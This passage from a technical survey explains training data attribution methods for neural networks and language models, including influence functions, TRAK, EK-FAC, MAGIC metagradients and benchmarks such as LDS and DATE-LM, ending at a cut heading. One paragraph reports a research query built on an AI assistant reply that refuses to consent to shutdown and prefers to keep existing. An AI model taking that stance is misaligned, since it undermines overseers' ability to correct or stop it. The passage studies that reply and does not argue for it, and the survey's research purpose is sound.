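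Suppose a model has a single weight θ, predicts θ for every input, and has loss ½(θ − y)². Trained on the targets 1, 2, 3 and 6, it settles at their mean, 3. Here H is 1 and the gradient on the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing this example changes θ by −0.75. The mean of the other three is 2, so the true change is −1. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature from all four examples, and removing one example removes a quarter of that curvature. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining curvature, 0.75, gives exactly −1. This corrected version is the one-step Newton formula. With a thousand examples, the correction would be about 0.1%.

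The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, so that the gradient in step 1 is zero, that H is invertible, and that the change in the data is small enough for a first derivative to describe it. Large networks usually violate the first two assumptions, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, because many different weights fit the data equally well and training stops before it reaches any of them. The a·b·x example shows both problems. With x = 1, a target of 1 and both weights at 1, the model fits perfectly, as it would with any other pair of weights whose product is 1. H then has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so we can't invert it. If the target is 4 and training has not yet moved the weights from 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the negative one gives the estimate the wrong sign along its eigenvector.

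The usual remedy is to replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and λI is a damping term. G is the Hessian the loss would have if the network were linear around its current weights. For the squared loss, G is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the training examples, so it contains the same gradients as the tangent kernel. If the loss is convex in the outputs, G has no negative eigenvalues, and adding λI makes the sum invertible. In the example, G has eigenvalues 2 and 0 for both targets.

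### How TRAK works

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a model linearized at the end of training. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", where the "after kernel" is the tangent kernel of the trained network.

1. Linearize the model. For a classifier that gives the correct answer a probability p, the output is f = log(p/(1 − p)). TRAK replaces it with f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*).
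2. Treat training as logistic regression. The cross-entropy loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of logistic regression. Because f is now linear in the weights, the whole network reduces to a logistic regression in which each example's input is its gradient.
3. Shorten the gradients. Each one has as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a vector φᵢ of a few thousand entries. This nearly preserves inner products, by the same lemma that Malladi and colleagues used for LoRA.
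4. Apply the one-step Newton formula for logistic regression. The effect of example i on the output for z is

τᵢ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where the rows of Φ are the vectors φᵢ of all training examples. The full formula also divides by 1 minus the example's share of the curvature, which was a quarter in the four-number example, and reweights ΦᵀΦ by the model's uncertainty on each example. Park and colleagues found that neither term helped, and dropped both.

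5. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, so that the scores depend less on the accidents of one run.

For tasks with many classes, a final step sets small scores to zero. The factor 1 − pᵢ lowers the scores of examples the model predicts confidently. An example with pᵢ = 0.99 counts one-fiftieth as much as one with pᵢ = 0.5, if their gradients are otherwise alike.

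### Why a kernel taken after training can be enough

TRAK uses only the final kernel, however much the kernel changed during training. In the a·b·x example with a target of 4, the kernel quadrupled and linearizing at the starting weights failed. Suppose dropping some examples would have moved the target to 4.1. At the trained weights, a = b = 2, the gradient is (2, 2), so the linear formula raises each weight by 0.025. The true output at the new weights is 4.1006. The large change in the kernel does no harm because it occurs in both the actual and counterfactual runs, and TRAK approximates only the small difference between where they end.

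TRAK works only if a network retrained without some of the examples would learn nearly the same features. Park and colleagues describe a first stage of training in which features change quickly and a second in which they hardly change, much as Fort and colleagues observed, and say that the final kernel models the second stage. If leaving out some examples would have changed which features the network learned early on, TRAK can't detect that effect.

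### Scoring the predictions

Testing an attribution method requires retraining, and Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to measure how well a method predicts the results. They draw random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training set, train a model on each, and record its output on a test example z. The method predicts each output by summing the scores τᵢ(z) of the training examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the m actual outputs and the m predictions, averaged over test examples. It is 1 if the method ranks the outputs correctly for every test example and about 0 if its scores have no predictive value.

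The evaluation used 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data, and averaged the outputs of five models per subset. It tested 2,000 examples per task. CIFAR-2 consists of the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, and the QNLI model is a pretrained BERT fine-tuned on 50,000 examples. The networks for the other tasks started from random weights.

| Task | Models used by TRAK | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels (models used) |
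|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 | 0.056 | – | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.199 (5,000) |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.145 (30,000) |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.344 (20,000) |

TracIn adds up inner products of gradients at several points during training. Datamodels use regression to fit their scores to the outputs of thousands of retrained models, and they can outperform TRAK when given enough retrained models. On QNLI, TRAK took about 11 hours on one GPU and datamodels took about four months.

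TRAK is clearly the best of the methods here that need little compute, but a rank correlation of 0.416 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the ranks. Some of the remaining variation comes from randomness in training, which no method could predict. With 100 models, TRAK's score on QNLI rises to 0.589. The comparison also puts the influence function at a disadvantage, because Park and colleagues computed it only for the last layer. Using more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer too, its score on QNLI with 100 models fell from 0.589 to 0.195, so much of its advantage comes from using gradients from the whole network.

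QNLI was also one of the tasks where linearization at θ0 did badly in Malladi and colleagues' experiments on RoBERTa. The two results concern different models and optimizers, and Park and colleagues removed a nonlinearity before the classifier because this raised the LDS. Still, both results fit the argument that a linear approximation at the end of training can work even on a task where one at the start does badly.

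Other tests show which parts of TRAK matter. On CIFAR-2, replacing (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ with the identity lowers the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056, about the level of TracIn, so comparing raw gradients is not enough. Leaving out 1 − pᵢ lowers the LDS to 0.391. On CIFAR-10, kernels from networks stopped after one pass through the data give an LDS of 0.100, compared with 0.265 after ten passes and 0.308 after 25. This is consistent with the early kernel lacking features that the network learns later. The final kernel also differs from run to run. When Park and colleagues averaged the kernels of 100 networks before computing scores, the LDS on CIFAR-2 was 0.120, compared with 0.499 when they averaged the scores.

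The LDS measures how well a method ranks retrained models, but not whether it gets the size of a change right. A more direct test is to remove particular examples and retrain. Park and colleagues did this with CLIP-style models trained on captioned photographs. For a given image and caption, removing the 400 examples that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between image and caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in the model's own embedding space lowered it by 0.11, and removing the examples that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect.

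### A different question from retraining

Influence estimates for neural networks often disagree with the results of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources:

- Retraining usually starts again from the initial weights, while the influence function describes a small move away from θ*. When many sets of weights fit the data, the two can end in different places.
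- Damping acts as a penalty on distance from θ*, which real retraining doesn't have.
- If training stopped before reaching a minimum, continuing it would change the model even with every example in place.
- The formula is a linear approximation.
- The solver inverts the curvature matrix only approximately.

The last two are errors, but the other three arise because the influence function measures a different quantity. In all the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these three differences were larger than the errors. In logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where training reaches a unique minimum, all five were small.

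They then wrote down the question that influence functions do answer. The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, gives the weights that minimize

(1/N) Σ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ*)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²

with ε = 1/N. D measures how far the prediction on a training example has moved from the trained model's prediction, and for the squared loss it is half the squared difference. The PBRF therefore starts from the finished model and makes it worse on one example while disturbing its other predictions, and its weights, as little as possible. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, likens influence functions to fine-tuning close to the final weights rather than to retraining from scratch.

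Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. The correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from θ* | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
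| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns show no consistent relation, and the negative numbers don't mean that influence functions predict the opposite of what retraining does. With 20 points, unrelated quantities often correlate at up to 0.4 in either direction, and the fully connected network had a rank correlation of 0.01 where the ordinary correlation was −0.55. The agreement with the PBRF is much stronger, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

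This seems to conflict with TRAK's results, since the LDS compares predictions with models retrained from scratch. A likely explanation is that removing one example among thousands changes a network less than a new random seed does. Removing half the data has a much larger effect, and Park and colleagues also averaged over several models to reduce the noise. But Bae and colleagues saw the linearization error rise sharply when they removed more examples.

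For language models, the main difficulty may be that training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. In a small two-layer transformer that Bae and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data, this contributed more than any other source to the disagreement between influence functions and retraining. They argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect, because the effect of extra training obscures what a single example did. A derivative taken through the whole training run would avoid the problem, since it needs neither a minimum nor an invertible Hessian.

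### Curvature for models with billions of weights

G has a row and a column for every weight, so for a large language model it is too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights.

The approximation treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of G has 16 trillion entries. The gradient for these weights is the product of the layer's input a and the gradient g at its output, as in the derivation of the LoRA kernel. An older method, K-FAC, assumes that a and g are statistically independent. The block then splits into two smaller matrices that can be inverted separately, the average of aaᵀ with 1 million entries and the average of ggᵀ with 16 million.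 EK-FAC keeps the directions that these two matrices define but remeasures the size of the gradients along each one, which takes another 4 million numbers. Porrello and colleagues used the same kind of factorization to keep task vectors from interfering with each other.

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF on several small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, a much slower iterative solver, and better than plain gradient inner products. They didn't run this check on the three larger models. They also didn't compare any estimate with retraining, which would have taken too much compute. They leave open how well the PBRF captures what people want to know about training, and they expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

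The most influential passages changed with model size. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages had little in common with the reply beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. No single passage had much effect. In the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, none would have raised the probability of the reply by more than a factor of 2.7.

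Training passages had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero, which is hard to reconcile with the impression of abstract understanding.

These results are about pretraining. Grosse and colleagues calculated the scores using only the fully connected layers of smaller pretrained models, while the reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They therefore read the scores as evidence of how a reply entered the model's initial repertoire, not of why the fine-tuned assistant chose it. They also searched only part of the pretraining text, about 10 million passages per query.

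### Gradients against text search

Searching the training data for similar text is a much simpler way to find the source of a statement. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million weights, on short encyclopedia texts, then compared how well the two approaches found the texts that state a fact the model had newly learned. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 means that a correct text always ranks first. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

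Park and colleagues then fine-tuned again without the 500 texts that a method ranked highest for each of 50 facts. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% with TRAK's choices but by only 10% with BM25's. Removing every text labelled as stating one of the facts lowered it by 12%, though that set was smaller, at about 11,000 texts compared with 18,000. The model had evidently learned some of the facts from texts that don't state them. They suggest that it may combine several facts or pick up a pattern. For example, it may learn that someone from Korea is Korean from a sentence saying that someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Keyword search is suited only to finding texts that support an answer, which may not be the texts that caused it.

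Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested more methods on larger models. To make the fact-tracing task harder for keyword search, they changed names in the training texts, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned false facts with less overlap in wording. In a second task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and asked each method to find them. A harder version added examples that resemble the unsafe ones in style but contain safe replies, such as refusals. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

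| Method | Facts: share of supporting texts found in the top 50 | Unsafe examples: average precision | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | – | – |
| Similarity of activations | 0.625 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of gradients (cosine) | 0.626 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS (cosine, adjusted for Adam) | 0.491 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.226 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
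| WildGuard, a safety classifier | – | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently outperforms simpler methods at tracing facts. In their results, the best gradient methods did beat keyword search, but on this model activation similarity, which needs no gradients, did just as well as those methods. Gradient methods had a clearer lead on the smaller Pythia-1B, where gradient cosine similarity scored 0.493 and EK-FAC 0.465, compared with 0.376 for activation similarity. EK-FAC is missing from the table because their implementation didn't scale to 8 billion weights.

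Every attribution method became much less accurate when the data included safe examples that resembled unsafe ones, while the safety classifier was hardly affected. The attribution methods seem to respond to style as much as to intent, which is a serious weakness when cleaning a dataset that already contains refusals. Still, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the model safer in a retraining test.

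Gradient methods worked less well for choosing fine-tuning data. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored slightly lower after training on data chosen by LESS or gradient similarity than after training on randomly chosen data. A weighted version of activation similarity matched random choice on one test and beat it on the other two, using about half as much computation as the gradient methods.

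### Why the benchmarks disagree

Benchmarks differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell why a method beats others on one and loses to them on another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, changed one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, so that the training documents were the only source of the answers. Then they measured what share of the documents about a fact each method ranked at the top.

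With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's result to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the made-up names appear in both the question and the right documents. Activation similarity did badly throughout, though it did well in Jiao and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues deliberately phrased their questions differently from the training documents, so a method that responds mostly to style would likely fail.

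Much of the trouble comes from how the methods sum gradients over a document's tokens, the words or word pieces that the model predicts one at a time. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and a well-trained model predicts them confidently. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. This factor is 0.01 for a token with p = 0.99 but 0.7 for an irrelevant token with p = 0.3, so the irrelevant tokens dominate the sum.

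Yu and colleagues removed the factor, which is equivalent to replacing log p with the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. For inner products of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents present, the share found rose from 1% to 35% with the first change alone, to 30% with the second alone, and to 100% with both. Across methods and settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points.

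This appears to contradict Park and colleagues, who found that dropping 1 − pᵢ made TRAK's predictions worse. One reason is that the two tests measure different things. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them should hardly change the model, so a method that predicts the effect of single removals is right to give each a low score. The benchmark counts those low scores as failures because it is meant to identify the documents that teach the fact. But this can't be the whole explanation. On the same encyclopedia texts that Park and colleagues used, Yu and colleagues found that removing the documents chosen by the log-odds version and retraining also did more damage, by a factor of up to 4.9. Removing many documents at once is a large change, and its effect may be much larger than the sum of the small first-order effects of removing each one.

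A benchmark score also gives little information about which documents a method will choose. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods with one another on seven LoRA-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, activations and word overlap agreed little on the overall ranking of the training data, and their agreement depended more on the task than on the model. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods can still score alike on benchmarks because they often agree on which of two documents matters more. Two methods with the same score may therefore give developers quite different lists of examples to remove.

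## Linearity in the training data without linearity in the weights

Attribution methods such as TRAK predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the effects of removing each one. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) calls this the additivity assumption. It is easy to confuse with the first-order approximation of a network because people call both linear.

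Give each training example a data weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss, so that 1 keeps the example and 0 removes it. Let F(w) be the output, on some fixed query, of the model that results from training with these data weights. Additivity means that

F(w) ≈ F(1) + Σ (∂F/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

where F(1) is the output after training on all the data. The tangent-kernel approximation is about a different function, f(x; θ), and says that it is linear in the network's own weights θ. Training turns w into θ, and this step can be very nonlinear even if the network is linear in θ. It can also be nearly linear when the network is not.

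### A linear model whose data effects don't add up

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, predicts θ for every input, and minimizes the squared error on nine zeros and one 10. It settles at their mean, 1. The output is exactly linear in θ, and the tangent kernel never changes. With data weights, the trained model is

θ(w) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The derivative with respect to the weight of a zero is (0 − 1)/10 = −0.1, so the first-order formula predicts that each deleted zero raises the estimate by 0.1.

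| Zeros deleted | First-order prediction | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.111 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 10 |

As in the earlier example with four numbers, every deletion makes the remaining ones count for more.

A rank correlation such as the LDS can be perfect despite this error. Suppose we delete five of the ten numbers at random. If the 10 is among them, the formula predicts a mean of 0.5 and the actual mean is 0. If it isn't, the formula predicts 1.5 and the actual mean is 2. The prediction is off by 0.5 in both cases, but it still ranks the subsets correctly.

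The first-order formula can fail more badly for kernel regression. Suppose two training inputs have the kernel matrix [2 1; 1 2], starting outputs of 0 and targets of 1. If training runs to the end, the model fits both examples exactly for any positive data weights. The derivative of its outputs with respect to the second weight is therefore zero, so the formula predicts that deleting the second example changes nothing. Deleting it actually lowers the output on the second input from 1 to 0.5.

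### A nonlinear model whose data effects nearly add up

If we train the a·b·x network from a = b = 1 on 1,000 examples with x = 1, half with a target of 3 and half with a target of 5, its output ends at 4. As before, this is far enough from the start for the linearized model to fail. If we remove ten of the examples with a target of 5 and retrain, the output is 3.9899. The first-order formula in the data weights predicts 3.99. As with TRAK, the formula only has to predict the small difference between the two runs' final outputs.

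Larger networks can behave in the same way. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivatives ∂F/∂wᵢ exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. TRAK and the classical influence function approximate them from the final weights.

### Differentiating through a training run

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as the learning rate or the data weights. For plain SGD, each training step is

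θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ_t)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and the sum runs over the examples in that step's batch. MAGIC then works backwards:

1. Train the model once, with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the data.
2. Compute v_T, the gradient of the query's output with respect to the final weights.
3. Go back one step. For each example in the batch, add −η ∇ℓᵢ(θ_t) · v_{t+1} to its score. This is the effect of its data weight through that step.
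4. Compute v_t = (I − ηH_t) v_{t+1}, where H_t is the Hessian of the batch's loss at θ_t. This gives the effect on the final output of a small change to the weights at step t. Return to step 3 until the beginning of the run.

The fourth step accounts for how later training amplifies or undoes an early change, which TracIn leaves out. The Hessian contains the network's second derivatives, so the calculation includes the gradient changes that a frozen kernel omits.

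In the mean example, with the loss ½ Σ wᵢ(θ − yᵢ)² and a learning rate of 0.05, H is 10 and each step backwards multiplies v by 0.5. Near the end of a long run, θ is 1, so the score of a data point with y = 0 is −0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = −0.1, as before. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, the classical influence function approximates the derivative through training if the run is long enough. The assumptions don't include a convex loss.

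The backward pass needs the weights from every step in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that stores a few and recomputes the rest. It splits the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each, then divides each segment the same way, beginning with the last. For a run of T steps, it stores about k log_k T states and runs the training about 1 + log_k T times. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, that means about 64 saved states and three training runs.

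MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs a separate backward pass for every query. TRAK and EK-FAC are slower for a single query, but additional queries require little extra compute.

### Why training has to be smooth

REPLAY works only if training is deterministic; otherwise, the states it recomputes would differ from the originals. The derivative, called a metagradient, is useful only if training is smooth in the data weights, meaning that doubling a small change to them roughly doubles its effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often isn't smooth and that its metagradients are often infinite.

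They measure smoothness with three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small perturbation and one with twice that perturbation. They check whether each weight moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Weights that move further count for more. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, smoothness improved when they widened the network, applied batch normalization before the nonlinearities instead of after, and scaled down the final output. For language models trained with Adam, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant under the square root in Adam's denominator, which stops the metagradient from blowing up.

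Smooth training is not the same as lazy training. Scaling the output up makes a network lazy, but Engstrom and colleagues scale it down.

Another way to get smoothness is to train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate only through the rest. Fine-tuning probably has an advantage here because it starts from a trained model, but the attribution scores then cover only the fine-tuning data. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the other changes matter. Engstrom and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy, while Gunn writes that keeping the additivity error small usually requires altering the learning algorithm significantly. In either case, a developer has to plan for this kind of attribution before training.

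### Accurate attribution without a fixed kernel

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with all other randomness fixed, and compared the predicted and actual losses on each query. For ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images removed, the average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. They also used LoRA to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B on about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples. On 32 multiple-choice exam questions, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, and the other methods did no better than chance.

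MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, though its accuracy declined as the share of data removed grew, up to 20%. One would expect this if F is smooth but curved.

The CIFAR-10 result shows why accurate attribution is not evidence for a valid tangent kernel. Ilyas and Engstrom didn't measure how much the kernel of their ResNet-9 changed, but given what Chizat et al. and Fort et al. found with similar networks on the same images, a kernel fixed at the start very probably doesn't describe how ResNet-9 learned. We also can't infer from the Gemma result whether the model's fine-tuning was close to linear in the weights. Poor attribution isn't evidence against a kernel either, because the first-order formula in the data weights failed badly even for the two-input kernel regression.

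Like the stepwise sum of Jeffares and colleagues, MAGIC needs the weights from every step of a finished training run. A developer could use it to estimate how a model would have turned out without 1% of its fine-tuning data, but not to predict the effect of fine-tuning on a new dataset.

### One run or the average of many

If we train again on the same data with a different random seed, we get a different model. For an attribution method with prediction F̂(w), the expected squared error over such runs is

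E[(F̂(w) − F(w))²] = (F̂(w) − E[F(w)])² + Var[F(w)]

A better method can reduce only the first term. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second by fixing the seed, so they predict how one particular model would have turned out with different data. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would also predict the average model, but an average prediction doesn't determine what any one run will do. The comparison with TRAK is somewhat unfair, because TRAK aims to predict typical behaviour rather than the outcome of one run.

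Scores from one training run may not carry over to another. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used MAGIC to score 512-token blocks of training data for small language models learning arithmetic. When the seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the new ranking of the same blocks correlated with the old one at between −0.01 and 0.09. Broader patterns did carry over. Worked examples and isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%.

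The order of the training data alone can change an example's influence score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of two images of the same digit between runs. One image had high influence when it came early and much lower influence when it came later.

They also show that the average effect of removing an example isn't always enough to decide which examples to delete. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another has a 10% chance of raising it by 1 point. The average gain is the same, but the first removal is better for someone who will retrain once and wants a reliable gain, and the second is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose predicting the whole distribution of outcomes.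 In a small regression problem, they found that removing one example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

The right kind of prediction therefore depends on its purpose. Explaining a deployed model's answer requires the effect of a data change on that model's own training run, while cleaning a dataset before retraining with a new seed requires the average effect across seeds or the distribution of effects.

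Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty when a model learns from its own answers. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a learner influences its own future data, changing one example also changes the data that comes later. A derivative that treats the later data as fixed leaves out part of the effect.

### Long runs and related examples

MAGIC's accuracy also depends on the length of the run. Lee and colleagues first tried to differentiate through all 30,518 steps of training a model with 86 million weights. The metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth multiplies the metagradient by about 10⁵³ over the run, which is more than 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the metagradient's size made the scores finite, but their LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another,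 which is indistinguishable from chance with 12 subsets each.

Short stretches worked much better. On a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues differentiated through four stretches of 100 steps, and the median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of them and 0.86 in the fourth. With the smaller model, the median fell to −0.08 when they extended a stretch to 400 steps, although they also changed the batch size. The number of steps can't be the only factor, because MAGIC also works on smooth image classifiers over longer runs. But a high score on one short fine-tuning run is only weak evidence that a longer one would score well.

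All these tests remove examples at random, while a developer would more often want to remove examples that have something in common. Additivity is less reliable for such groups. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the average score of the worked examples was close to zero, which suggests that removing all of them would have little effect. When the researchers removed these examples from a longer continuation of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The scores came from a shorter run, so this isn't a direct test of the formula, but it shows that a group can matter a great deal even when its members' scores nearly cancel. *Under the Influence* (2026) also describes leave-one-out effects as prone to missing the effects of groups.

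Gunn solves this by adding higher-order terms in the data weights. In the mean example, the prediction for deleting five zeros becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which approaches the correct answer of 2. Storing every second-order term would take one number for each pair of training examples, so Gunn estimates the terms from derivatives in random directions. The proof that this works requires F to be stable, meaning the terms shrink quickly enough as their order rises.

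Gunn tested the method on microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names. He used it to predict what the model's loss on the name "max" would have been if training had left out all 18 names that contain an "x". The first-order prediction was inaccurate, and adding higher-order terms improved it. The same calculation can be reused for any later query, but it used 500 random directions, each of which requires at least as much compute as a training run. Nobody yet knows how stability changes with the size of the model or the dataset.

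### Cheaper estimates

For 500 queries, exact MAGIC would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of backward passes by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so one pass can start from a weighted sum of the queries' gradients and return the same weighted sum of their scores. The researchers then estimate each query's scores from a limited number of these sums. Of their two methods, MAGE chooses the sums to recover the scores as accurately as possible, while SPELL chooses them to give every query equal importance.

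They tested both methods on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on short children's stories. The LDS for 500 queries was:

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
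| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a fifth of the passes, SPELL thus reaches about half of the exact method's correlation. MAGE looks worse here because a few queries have far larger scores than the rest, and it concentrates on those. With 1,000 queries and 500 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's LDS was 0.92 for the quarter of queries with the largest scores, as high as the exact method's, but 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest. SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59 on the same quarters.

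*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) improves a different shortcut, which approximates the Hessians and computes a summary of each training example that doesn't depend on the query. Earlier versions assumed plain SGD even when the model had been trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Correcting this raised the rank correlation on GPT-2 from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they come from removing one example from a single training step rather than a subset from the whole run.

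The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. For the language model Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher.

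## One step of safety training to first order

Before starting safety training, a developer can use a linear analysis to estimate how one small update on a single example will affect the model's other answers. This can work even if the kernel later changes too much for the analysis to predict the whole run.

### How one update changes other answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to turn them into probabilities, written π. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, consider one gradient step on a prompt x_u with answer y_u. To first order, the log-probabilities of the answers to another prompt x_o change by

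Δ log π(x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

- G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on x_u. For the cross-entropy loss, it is the model's probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for y_u and 0 for everything else.
- K is the eNTK at the current weights, with one entry for each pair of logits. It determines how far the push on x_u changes the logits on x_o.
- A = I − 1πᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every logit equally changes nothing.

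Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. It refuses a harmful request with probability 0.2, and we train it to refuse, so G is (−0.8, 0.8). On a harmless request it refuses with probability 0.1. If ηK is 0.1 times the identity matrix, the logits on the harmless request change by +0.08 and −0.08. The average of these changes, weighted by the model's probabilities, is −0.064, so the log-probability of refusing rises by 0.144, and the probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.114. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives 0.115. If the model already refused the harmful request with probability 0.99, G would be 80 times smaller, and so would the change in log-probability on the harmless request.

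*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this decomposition to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but only for the first token of the answer. For longer answers, Ren and Sutherland treat the prompt and the preceding tokens of the given answer as the input for each prediction, then sum the contributions of all the training tokens. The kernel therefore depends on the answers as well as the prompts.

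### How stable the kernel must be

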